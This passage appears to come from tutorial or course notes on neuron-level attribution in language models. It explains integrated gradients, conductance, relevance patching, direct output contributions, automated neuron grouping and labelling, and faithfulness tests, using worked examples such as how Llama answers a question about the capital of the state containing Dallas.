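IG(u) = (h_u − b_u) × (1/n) Σ_i ∂y/∂h_u (at point i)

In the example, suppose that h1 and h2 rise together from 0 to 1. During the first half of the path, their sum is below the cap and the gradient for each is 2. During the second half, the gradient for each is 0. The average gradient is 1, so each neuron scores 1. The scores add up to 2, which is how much the target falls when both neurons are removed.

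Now suppose that h1 rises alone while h2 stays at 1. The sum never falls below 1, so the gradient is 0 along the whole path and h1 scores 0. In general, adding up a function's slope along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. When only one neuron moves, those ends are the normal run and the ablation, so with enough steps the score equals the ablation effect. Calculating it this way takes n forward and n backward passes, while the ablation takes one forward pass. In Arora and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients on activations, only the scored neuron moves. Code that moves a whole layer at once calculates something else, and a reader can't tell from the name "integrated gradients" which one a study used.

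Conductance settles the matter by moving the input. Let x be the actual input, as a list of numbers x_i, let x′ be the baseline input, and let α go from 0 to 1 as one turns into the other in a straight line. A neuron's conductance, as Dhamdhere and colleagues defined it, is then

Cond(u) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂y/∂h_u × ∂h_u/∂x_i dα

This takes the integrated gradients of every input and keeps only the part that passes through neuron u. Calculated literally, it requires the gradient of each neuron with respect to each input. Shrikumar and colleagues removed that requirement with the chain rule. On a straight path, x_i − x′_i is the rate at which x_i changes with α. Multiplying it by ∂h_u/∂x_i and adding over all inputs gives the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes, so

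Cond(u) = ∫ ∂y/∂h_u × dh_u/dα dα

In practice, the researcher picks n inputs along the line and runs a forward and a backward pass on each. They multiply the gradient at each input by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous input, and add the products. The same n passes can be used for every neuron in the model.

Conductance has the conservation property: the scores of a complete hidden layer add up to y(x) − y(x′). In the example, h1 and h2 form such a layer, and so does the later neuron k. If the input moves h1 and h2 together, they score 1 each and k scores 2, so each layer's total is 2. Adding all three scores would give 4, because the influence of h1 and h2 passes through k and would count twice.

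Conservation is weaker in a transformer because some of the input's influence bypasses each MLP through the residual stream, so the neurons in one MLP account only for the part that goes through them. Conservation across a whole layer is also weak evidence that the scores for a few of its neurons are accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of the neurons in a layer of their digit-recognition network and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Integrated gradients was no more accurate than the gradient multiplied by the change in activation, though they warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

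The total is fixed, but the path determines how it is split between h1 and h2. If the input path activated h1 fully before h2 began to rise, h1 would get 2 and h2 would get 0. Nothing in the trained network makes this order more correct than raising both together. Even a straight line between two inputs can activate the neurons in this order, because the layers before them are nonlinear. The inputs along the line also fall between two texts and are unlike anything in the model's training data.

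Some studies simplify the sum by averaging the gradient over the path and multiplying by the neuron's total change in activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this matches conductance only if the activation changes at a roughly constant rate. Suppose the gradient is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, while the neuron's activation stays at 0 in the first half and rises to 1 in the second. The neuron's conductance is 0 because its activation changes only while the gradient is 0, but the simplified formula gives 1.

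Too few steps cause a different error. With both neurons rising together and five evenly spaced points, the gradients for each neuron are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the two scores add up to 1.6 instead of 2. Where conservation should hold, this error is easy to detect by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the target.

Arora and colleagues use ten steps. Moving the input takes ten forward and ten backward passes for the whole model. Moving one layer's activations at a time takes ten of each per layer, or 320 of each for Llama's 32 layers. Moving every component separately quickly becomes impractical. In Zhang and Wang's tests on models with at least 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients needed about 25 days of GPU time per task.

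### Relevance patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, doesn't use a path. It starts with the target at the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it so that the total stays the same. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine this with patching. The score has the same form as before,

RelP(u) = (h_u − b_u) × ρ_u

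but ρ_u comes from a backward pass that treats some of the model's intermediate values as constants. The rules for an architecture like Llama's are as follows.

| Operation | Formula | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | r_i / √(ε + mean of r²) | Hold the denominator fixed |
| SiLU | z × σ(z) | Hold σ(z) fixed |
| Attention | Σ_j A_j v_j | Hold the attention weights A_j fixed |
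| Product in the gated MLP | a × b | Halve the gradient for each factor |

The rules don't change the forward pass, so the model's answer stays the same. In code, each rule detaches a value from the gradient calculation. Calculating the scores takes as much compute as gradient times activation.

After the first three changes, the only nonlinear step left is the product. For example, in 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient for the first factor is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for the second factor is 2, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, since setting either to zero would make the product zero, and the scores add up to 12. Halving the gradients reduces each score to 3, so the scores add up to 6, the value of the product.

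A neuron in Llama comes after the multiplication in its own MLP, so the halving rule doesn't affect the neuron's direct influence on the output. The rule does affect influence that passes through later MLPs. Each of these reads the residual stream twice, once for the gate and once for the up-projection, so without the rule the credit passing through would double at each MLP.

Fixing σ(z) also stops the gate value and the activation from getting scores of opposite sign, as they did in an earlier example with a gate value of −2. With σ(−2) fixed at 0.12, the gate's score before halving is −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, the same as the activation's.

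The published rules don't cover a cap like the one in the two-neuron example, but the SiLU rule suggests a way to handle it. We can write min(s, 1) as s × c, where s is h1 + h2 and c is the number that makes the two equal, here 0.5. With c held fixed, the target becomes 2 × 0.5 × (h1 + h2), both gradients are 1, and each neuron scores 1. In the saturated case, with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, the same rule correctly gives 2 to h1 and 0 to h2.

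So RelP can give credit where the ordinary gradient is zero, in one backward pass. But its scores no longer estimate the effect of ablating one neuron. When h1 and h2 are both 1, ablating either one alone has no effect, and a score of 1 instead describes a share of the output.

Arora and colleagues show that RelP has the conservation property when the baseline is zero and the halving rule applies. It generally lacks this property with a counterfactual baseline, because the fixed values all come from the actual input. If a product's factors are 2 and 3 on the actual input and 1 and 1 on the counterfactual one, the scores are (2 − 1) × 1.5 = 1.5 and (3 − 1) × 1 = 2. They add up to 3.5, but the product changes by 5.

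RelP's characteristic error comes from holding the attention weights fixed. Suppose a neuron mainly makes a later attention head give more weight to "Dallas". Ablating the neuron would shift the head's attention elsewhere and might change the answer, but RelP gives the neuron no credit for this effect. RelP also gives no credit for changing the size of the residual stream, and so the denominator in the normalisation step. Checking RelP's list against ablations or ordinary gradients is worthwhile when the answer depends on which of several names or places the model picks out of the prompt.

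Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts, again about one person giving something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. These figures are for whole MLP layers, and RelP's advantage is probably much smaller for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues expect the gradient to work better on small components such as neurons, because the effect of a smaller change is closer to linear. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also name a disadvantage of RelP, which is that its rules have to fit the model's architecture, while the ordinary gradient works on any model.

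### Direct contribution to the output vocabulary

Every method so far measures influence through the whole network. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, measure only what a neuron adds straight to the output. They convert the residual stream into probabilities early, once with the neuron's output added and once without:

direct(u) = log p(w | r + h_u v_u) − log p(w | r)

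Here w is the answer token, v_u is the neuron's output column, and r is the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output. The term p(w | r) is the probability w would have if the model skipped all later layers, multiplied r by its output matrix, and applied the softmax. One forward pass supplies r and the activations. Scoring each neuron then takes only a multiplication and a softmax over the vocabulary.

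A neuron's score depends on what is already in the residual stream. Yu and Ananiadou use a vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 3 per cent. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits raises this probability to 20 per cent, for a score of 1.81. If the neuron's activation doubles, it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, which raises the probability to 64 per cent, for a score of 3.00, less than double the first score. If the first token's logit had been 8 instead of 1, its probability would already have been 97 per cent, and the neuron at its original activation would have scored 0.02.

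In the earlier example, suppose k adds its 2 directly to the answer's logit, and h1 and h2 only activate k. Then k has a positive direct score, and h1 and h2 have none. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons like k "value neurons" and those that activate them "query neurons". They base the terms on a loose comparison with attention and also apply them to units inside attention heads.

To find query neurons, they use the value neuron's input weights. In a simple MLP, a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the inner product between the residual stream and one row of the input matrix. Since the residual stream is a sum of contributions, that inner product is a sum too, and each earlier neuron's part in it is

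query(q → u) = h_q v_q · k_u

where k_u is the row of input weights for value neuron u. In the example, h1 and h2 each contribute 1. These add up to 2 although k is only 1, because the formula ignores the cap. Yu and Ananiadou argue that the nonlinearity seldom changes which contributions are largest. Their formula is for an MLP with one input matrix, however. A neuron in a gated MLP has two rows, one for the gate and one for the up-projection, and the two can rank the query neurons differently.

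The calculation also covers only one step, from the query neuron to the value neuron at the same token position. In the reported results, attention units in the middle and later layers account for most of the value neurons' activation, and MLP neurons in earlier layers mostly activate those attention units. Tracing the answer back to an early neuron at "Dallas" would therefore take at least two such steps, each of which adds an approximation.

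Direct scores tend to be higher for neurons in late layers. In Llama 7B, an older model with 32 layers numbered from 0, Yu and Ananiadou's highest-scoring neurons were all in layers 17 to 31. An early neuron can strongly affect the answer without directly promoting any word, and the residual stream it writes to may not yet resemble a prediction. Neurons at any position except the last have no direct effect on the next token. Kramár and colleagues consider the main limitation of direct effects to be that they miss neurons that work entirely through later components. A late neuron can also score too high if later layers undo its contribution.

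The direct score is therefore useful for the last step of an explanation, such as finding which neurons push the model to output "Austin" once it has identified the state as Texas. The earlier steps require a total effect. The table gives the scores of h1 and h2 under each method, with both activations at 1 and a baseline of zero.

| Method | Passes needed | Effect measured | Usual error | h1, h2 |
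|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating or patching one neuron at a time | One forward pass per activation | Total effect of changing that neuron alone | Misses neurons that can replace each other | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times activation | One forward, one backward | First-order estimate of the ablation effect | Saturation and cancellation | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron moving | n forward and n backward per activation | Ablation effect, by a longer route | Same as ablation, plus error from too few steps | 0, 0 |
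| Conductance, with h1 and h2 rising together | n forward and n backward in all | Share of the change between two inputs | Division of credit depends on the path | 1, 1 |
| RelP | One forward, one backward | Share of the target, with attention weights and normalisation fixed | No credit for changing where the model attends | 1, 1 |
| Direct contribution | One forward | Effect straight on the output | Misses neurons that work through later layers | 0, 0 |

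## From a list of neurons to an explanation of one answer

A score shows how much a neuron contributed to an answer, but not what the neuron did. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues were left with 257 neurons, each with a RelP score of at least 0.5 per cent of the target. To get from these to an explanation such as "the model identified the state as Texas and then named its capital", they had to work out what the neurons do, group those with similar roles, and check that the groups affect the answer as they should if the explanation is correct.

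The 257 scores add up to more than 128 per cent of the target, because an early neuron often affects the answer through later ones and the scores of both include the same influence. The scores are therefore not separate shares of the answer, and a claim such as "the Texas neurons account for 10 per cent of the answer" makes little sense if the neurons come from different layers.

### Six groups

Arora and colleagues interpreted the neurons using automatically written descriptions. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match the categories Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model.

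| Group | Neurons | Layers | Role in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Represents the idea of a capital |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | Represents the idea of a state |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Represents the city in the question |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Represents the state containing it |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Pushes the model to name a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Pushes the model towards "Austin" |

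The layers roughly fit the proposed order of events, with Dallas first, Texas next and "Austin" last. But some of the labels are more specific than the neurons they describe. According to the researchers' notes, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the boundary between this group and the "Texas" group is less clear than the names suggest.

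The sign of the activation also matters, because a neuron's positive and negative activations often occur on different kinds of text. Choi and colleagues found one neuron whose activations were most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and most positive on phrases such as "east coast". They therefore wrote a separate description for each sign. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group, has a negative activation on the Dallas question, so the description of its positive activations is irrelevant there.

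### Steering the groups

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the activations of all the neurons in a group by the same factor α and letting the model recalculate everything after them. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the group, 2 doubles its activations, and a negative factor reverses their sign. For each group, they selected one factor between −4 and 4 and recorded the most probable next tokens.

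Suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction, and the changes fit the groups' proposed roles. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because if the model had simply associated Dallas with Austin, there would be no obvious reason for it to name the capitals of the wrong states.

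The researchers then tested neuron 8,079 alone on all 50 questions in their dataset. Its description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They scaled its activation by nine factors from 0 to 2 and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. On most questions, scaling the neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This test is more convincing than the group tests because it uses one neuron and the same set of factors throughout, and because most of the questions played no part in choosing the neuron. But it mainly concerns the second step, from the state to its capital, and gives little information about how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

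The choice of 23 neurons is the biggest weakness of the explanation. The other 234 also passed the threshold, but the explanation gives them no role. The researchers also knew which categories they hoped to find, and a search for Texas among 257 descriptions of neurons involved in a question about Dallas is likely to succeed. The steering results reduce this worry because steering the groups had the predicted effects. A useful control would be to steer groups of the same size drawn from the other 234 neurons, with the same freedom to choose the steering factor.

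Being free to choose the factor is itself a problem. If a neuron has an activation of 2, ablating it changes the activation by 2. A factor of −4 changes it by 10, to −8, which may be far outside the neuron's normal range. A group that changes the answer only under such a large intervention can influence the answer, but its contribution to the original answer may have been small. The failure of the "state" group shows that a free choice of factor doesn't guarantee success. Even so, an explanation is easier to judge if it includes every group's result at a factor of zero, or the results for the whole range of factors.

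The list also excludes 12 always-active neurons, which the researchers removed beforehand. That makes sense for finding what is specific to Dallas and Texas, but producing "Austin" may still depend on those neurons, so the remaining list can't be treated as a complete account of what produces the answer.

Researchers who have many related questions can select neurons without relying on their descriptions. Arora and colleagues used 10,000 addition problems to look for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron's score is higher on a random problem with a given property than on a random problem without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of problem, while values near 0 or 1 mean that it separates them almost perfectly. For each of the ten digits, they found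 a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The same approach could find "Texas" neurons by comparing questions about Texan cities with questions about other cities, although it would need many of both.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for grouping neurons that doesn't require labelled questions. The method links neurons that repeatedly appear together in the attributions for different prompts, then finds tightly linked groups. These groups cover a substantial fraction of prompts but leave many unexplained.

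### Connections between neurons

The explanation for "Austin" describes a sequence, so it also needs evidence that the "Texas" neurons affect the "say a capital" neurons. Arora and colleagues measure such a connection by treating the later neuron's activation as the target. For an earlier neuron s and a later neuron t, the earlier neuron's contribution is

c(s → t) = h_s × ∂h_t/∂h_s

where the gradient comes from RelP's modified backward pass. They then convert the contribution into a share of the later neuron's score:

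flow(s → t) = c(s → t) / h_t × score(t)

In an invented example, neuron t has an activation of −4 and a score of 1.2 logits. Neuron s has an activation of 2, and the gradient is −0.5, so s contributes −1 to the activation of t. That is a quarter of −4, so the flow is a quarter of 1.2, or 0.3 logits. Dividing by h_t, the activation of t, is necessary because activations can be negative. Without the division, the contribution of −1 would make s seem to work against t, although s helps produce the negative activation that supports the answer.

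The gradient in this formula can measure either a total or a direct effect. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1, neuron B copies it, and neuron C adds A's activation to twice B's:

B = A = 1

C = A + 2B = 3

The total effect of A on C is 3, because changing A also changes B, but the direct effect is only 1. If a diagram shows total effects, the arrow from A to C has a weight of 3 and the arrow from B to C has a weight of 2. These add up to 5, although C is only 3, because the route through B counts twice. If the diagram shows direct effects, the weights are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, and a reader can see A's indirect influence by following the arrows through B.

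To calculate direct effects, Arora and colleagues block the gradient through all the MLPs between the two neurons. They still let it flow through attention, because that is the only way a neuron at "Dallas" can affect a neuron at the end of the question. A "direct" connection can therefore pass through attention heads that the diagram doesn't show. Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, the diagram also omits a neuron's influence on which words those heads attend to.

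The researchers compared the two versions on the subject-verb agreement test. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence, and kept only the strongest connections. Selecting by direct effect worked better than selecting by total effect or by integrated gradients. With about 100,000 connections, the direct version preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb, measured from a baseline with everything ablated. That is a good result for the method, but a diagram with 100,000 arrows is too large to read. For the Dallas question, *ADAG* shows only the 50 strongest connections between groups of neurons, so a missing arrow doesn't mean there is no connection.

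### Neuron descriptions

Names such as "Texas" and "say a capital" depend heavily on the neuron descriptions. The usual method for producing these descriptions comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect when it released them.

Choi and colleagues adapted this method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the model on a million chat conversations and a large sample of web pages, cut into short snippets, and collected the snippets with the most extreme activations for each neuron. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read 10 to 20 of these snippets at a time, with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, and proposed a description each time. This produced 25 descriptions per neuron, although Arora and colleagues report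 20.

A second model, the simulator, then used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of 25 new snippets, 20 that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For one neuron in layer 31, a description about word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored 0.86, while four others, including one about stability and reliability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

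The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in the activations. The test also covers mostly the snippets on which the neuron is most active. Choi and colleagues warn in a footnote that neurons with high attribution scores often have activations outside this range, and that the descriptions may not fit such cases. For example, a neuron could respond strongly to the names of Texan cities and weakly to American place names in general. If its activation on the Dallas question is weak, the description "Texan cities" may suit the explanation but still be wrong about what the neuron is responding to.

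Several of the automatic descriptions in the agreement test are poor. Neuron 12,056 in layer 19 has the highest score at "secretaries" in the sentences about secretaries and cars. The description of its positive activations concerns "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and the description of its negative activations mentions direct references to objects or concepts. Arora and colleagues read the snippets themselves and noticed that the negative activations occurred on plural subjects in English. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns, but the description of those activations concerns words for qualities or categories. Only the description of its negative activations mentions a plural suffix, so a search for "plural" would find this neuron by luck and probably miss neuron 12,056.

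A single description may also be too narrow for a neuron with several meanings. Liu and colleagues treat the snippets that activate such a neuron as a mixture of concepts and look for a separate description of each. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into more specific subunits. One of its examples, a neuron from a small Google model, responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron still has an automatic interpretation score of 0.93, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning.

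Changing the input tests a neuron's label better than reading more snippets does. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, another set of course notes, describes a system called MAIA that proposes inputs for a neuron, looks at the resulting activations and designs further experiments. A person can do the same for a supposed "Texas" neuron. If the label is right, the activation should stay high when "Houston" replaces "Dallas" and drop when "Chicago" replaces it. If it stays high for "Chicago" too, the neuron probably responds to large American cities, and the label should change.

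EleutherAI, a research group, has experimented with asking the describing model to list the tokens that the neuron makes more likely before writing the explanation, so that the explanation also takes account of the neuron's effect on the output. That effect depends on the prompt, however, so calculating it on the specific prompt is more informative for a single answer.

### Automating the explanation

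In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues do this for every neuron in the circuit, and they also automate the grouping and labelling. They calculate two profiles for each neuron on each prompt. The input profile shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation:

input(i) = x_i · ∂h/∂x_i

Here x_i is the list of numbers that represents token i, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The output profile shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the five highest logits:

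output(j) = h × ∂z_j/∂h

For a neuron that represents Texas, most of the input profile should come from "Dallas", and the output profile should favour "Austin" and "Texas" over "Oklahoma". Both profiles come from the prompt itself, which avoids describing the neuron by its behaviour on unrelated texts.

*ADAG* then groups neurons with similar profiles. It measures similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. This gives an input similarity a and an output similarity b for each pair of neurons on each prompt. After replacing negative values with zero, *ADAG* combines them with the harmonic mean:

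similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the output similarity is negative, the result is zero. This keeps neurons with opposing effects apart, since steering them together could cancel those effects.

*ADAG* averages each pair's similarities over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups, and they used 64 for the capitals questions. Almost no pairs within these groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23 per cent for three standard clustering methods. But the boundaries between groups were not very sharp. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons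 are much more similar to their own group than to the nearest other one, was only 0.19. A different number of groups could therefore give a noticeably different explanation.

A language model then writes candidate descriptions of each group's average input and output profiles. As with single neurons, a simulator predicts the profile from each description, and the method keeps the description whose prediction correlates best with the actual profile. Another model condenses the two selected descriptions into a short label.

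The researchers compared the labels with human ones on eight groups that people had put together by hand for the Dallas question. These are the six above plus "location" and "say a location". An expert wrote descriptions from the same information the language model received, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Input, human | Input, model | Output, human | Output, model |
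|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model's descriptions scored about as well as the expert's for inputs and much better for outputs. But the comparison favours the model, because its score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same simulator that did the scoring. The simulators may also predict better from machine-written descriptions. Choi and colleagues trained the input simulator on such descriptions, and for outputs Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. The results justify using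 a model to label hundreds of groups, but not treating its labels as more accurate than an expert's.

Some of the labels are visibly unreliable. One group's input description begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader". *ADAG*'s appendix calls group 36 "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another, and it calls group 39 both "small state names" and "Delaware Wyoming". Anyone relying on a label should check the profiles behind it.

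*ADAG* uses stricter steering tests than the earlier ones because it sets every group to zero instead of choosing a factor for each. Only one of the 25 groups with reported results on the Dallas question changed the top answer when ablated. Ablating that group, "capital city first token", raised "Texas" to 93.4 per cent, and on another question it changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California". Ablating "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent, but "Austin" still came first. These results support both steps of the explanation. They also suggest that some of the earlier changes in the top answer may have depended on nonzero factors, though the groups differ.

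The groups can also help explain a wrong answer. On a question where the answer should be "Atlanta", the model appears to give "Georgia" a higher probability. With an irrelevant group for Massachusetts abbreviations ablated, for example, it gives "Georgia" 62.9 per cent and "Atlanta" 33.8 per cent. Ablating a group labelled "state name bias" reverses the order, with 43.6 per cent for "Atlanta" and 34.0 per cent for "Georgia". The model seems to have encoded the capital, but neurons that promote state names outweighed that information.

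Addition gave less clear results. For 18 + 24, neither ablating nor doubling any single group changed the top answer from 42. But ablating the group "correct even operand sums" brought 41 and 43 into the five most probable answers, at 2.8 and 1.5 per cent, as one would expect if the group helps the model choose an even number.

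## Testing whether high-scoring neurons matter

A neuron's score only estimates how the model would respond if that neuron were changed, so a list of high-scoring neurons needs testing. For 18 + 24, ablating any one of the groups of high-scoring neurons left the answer at 42. To test a list, the researcher changes the neurons on it, runs the model again, and compares the result with the effect of similar changes to other neurons.

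### Removing and keeping neurons

The tests start from a ranking of neurons by the absolute value of their scores. In the simplest test, the researcher ablates the k highest-scoring neurons together and records how far the target falls. A large fall shows that the answer depended on something in the set, but not necessarily on every neuron in it. Ablating enough neurons will ruin any answer, so it is best to try several values of k, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, and report the result for each.

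The opposite test keeps the top k neurons and sets all the others to their baselines. This is much harder to pass, because keeping 257 activations in a 20-token question means replacing the rest of the 9.2 million, and thousands of omitted neurons with tiny scores can together have a large effect.

A list of neurons can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the model outputs "Austin" only if neurons A and B are both active, and the list contains only A. Removing A changes the answer, but keeping only A doesn't preserve it. If either neuron is enough by itself, keeping only A preserves the answer, but removing A has no effect.

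The next test removes the neurons with scores closest to zero, for example the lowest 30 per cent by absolute score. The answer should stay the same. If it doesn't, the method gave low scores to neurons that matter, a mistake that removing the top neurons can't reveal. The ranking has to use absolute scores because the bottom of a signed ranking contains the neurons that oppose the answer most strongly, and removing those would raise the target.

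These results mean little without a control. Suppose removing the top 50 neurons lowers the logit of "Austin" by 6. The researcher then draws 99 random sets of 50 neurons and finds that removing any one set lowers the logit by at most 0.2. If the scores contained no information, the top set would have only a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the logit the most.

Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons have almost no effect on any particular answer. A stricter control draws the same number of random neurons from each layer as the list has in that layer. Neurons in the last layers write almost directly to the output, so a method that gave high scores to everything in those layers could beat the first control without identifying the right neurons. If random sets from the same layers lower the logit by 4, most of the original fall of 6 comes from the choice of layers. When the list covers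 several token positions, the random sets should match those too.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually summarise tests of a whole circuit in two ratios. Arora and colleagues define them as

faithfulness = average of [m(C) − m(∅)] / average of [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = average of [m(not C) − m(∅)] / average of [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the target, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the averages are over the test inputs. m(M) is the target's value in the normal model. For m(C), only the neurons in the circuit keep their actual activations, and for m(not C), only the neurons outside it do. For m(∅), no neurons do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Some papers also use "completeness" to mean conservation, which is an unrelated property.

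In an invented example, the logit difference in favor of "are" is 4 in the normal model, 0.5 with every neuron replaced, 3.8 with only the circuit kept, and 0.6 with only the circuit replaced. Faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or 0.94, and completeness is 0.1 / 3.5, or 0.03. Faithfulness can rise above 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that work against the correct answer.

The main tests use averages over a dataset as the replacement values. The paper's equation replaces the circuit's own neurons, but the text makes clear that all the other neurons should be replaced instead. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention blocks still run as usual. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the circuit restores everything the neurons contribute beyond their average behaviour, and the rest of the model may still be essential.

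### The agreement experiment

Arora and colleagues applied these measures to the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, using four types of sentence. One type was as short as "The parents", and the others put more words between the subject and the verb or added a second noun that could mislead the model. For each type, they averaged each unit's scores over 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences. They then built circuits of different sizes from the units with the highest averages and tested them on 40 new pairs.

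The first experiments used integrated gradients with ten backward passes. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits with similar faithfulness and completeness, but still somewhat larger than SAE-feature circuits. Relevance patching, which needs one backward pass, did better in almost every setting. With it, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE features. A five-word sentence involves more than two million activations, so 200 is a very small share.

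If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include the error term if its score was high enough, and that term can restore much of the model's behaviour without explaining any of it. Arora and colleagues also repeated the integrated-gradients tests on two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and again found much smaller circuits with activations than with MLP outputs.

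This is strong evidence that averaged scores can find a small set of neurons that controls subject-verb agreement. It doesn't validate the list for any single sentence, because the scores for each circuit were averaged over 300 pairs. A neuron that was crucial in only one pair would probably have been left out.

The test results are averages as well. If a circuit restores 150 per cent of the model's normal preference on half of the sentences and 50 per cent on the other half, its faithfulness is a perfect 1, although it doesn't match the model on any sentence. The formula also averages the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, so sentences where the model has a stronger preference count more. A sentence with a preference of 8 logits counts four times as much as one with a preference of 2, if both preferences fall to zero when every neuron is replaced.

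### Testing a single answer

To test a list of neurons for one answer, the researcher needs to calculate the scores, make the intervention and run the controls on the same input. They should also choose the target, the baseline and the set sizes before looking at the results. For the Dallas question, they might test both removing the 10, 50 and 257 highest-scoring neurons and keeping only those neurons, then compare each result with the results for 99 random sets from the same layers and positions.

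An average baseline is harder to choose for a single question than for the agreement sentences. Agreement sentences of a given type all have the subject at the same position, so a neuron's average at that position has a clear meaning. For the Dallas question, the researcher could average over variants that name other cities or over ordinary text. These two baselines remove different information, so both are worth trying.

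The ratios can also mislead on a single input. Suppose the preference is 1.2 logits normally, 1.0 with every neuron replaced, and 1.4 with only the circuit kept. Faithfulness is then 0.4 / 0.2, or 2, even though the three values differ by less than half a logit. The raw values make this clear, so they belong in the report.

A logit difference also misses changes to any token outside the pair. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary:

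KL = Σ_i p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

where p(i) is the normal probability of token i and q(i) is its probability after the intervention. If nothing changes, KL is 0. For example, ablating the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent. Treating all the other tokens as one, this gives a KL of 0.49.

One successful test could be luck, so the researcher should repeat the entire procedure on other inputs, making a new list of neurons for each, and report how much the results vary. For example, saying that the lists beat the same-layer controls on 82 of 100 questions is much more useful than giving an average effect, especially if the report also describes the 18 failures.

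*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* shows how to report such a spread. One group in Llama 3.1 8B has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without checking whether the group had passed earlier tests on them, and measured the KL for each. They intervened only in those six layers and only at the last token.

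| Intervention | Median KL | Average change in the probability of the original top token |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Ablate all MLP neurons in the six layers except four that are always active | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-active ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Ablate six random neurons | Mostly near 0 | Not given |

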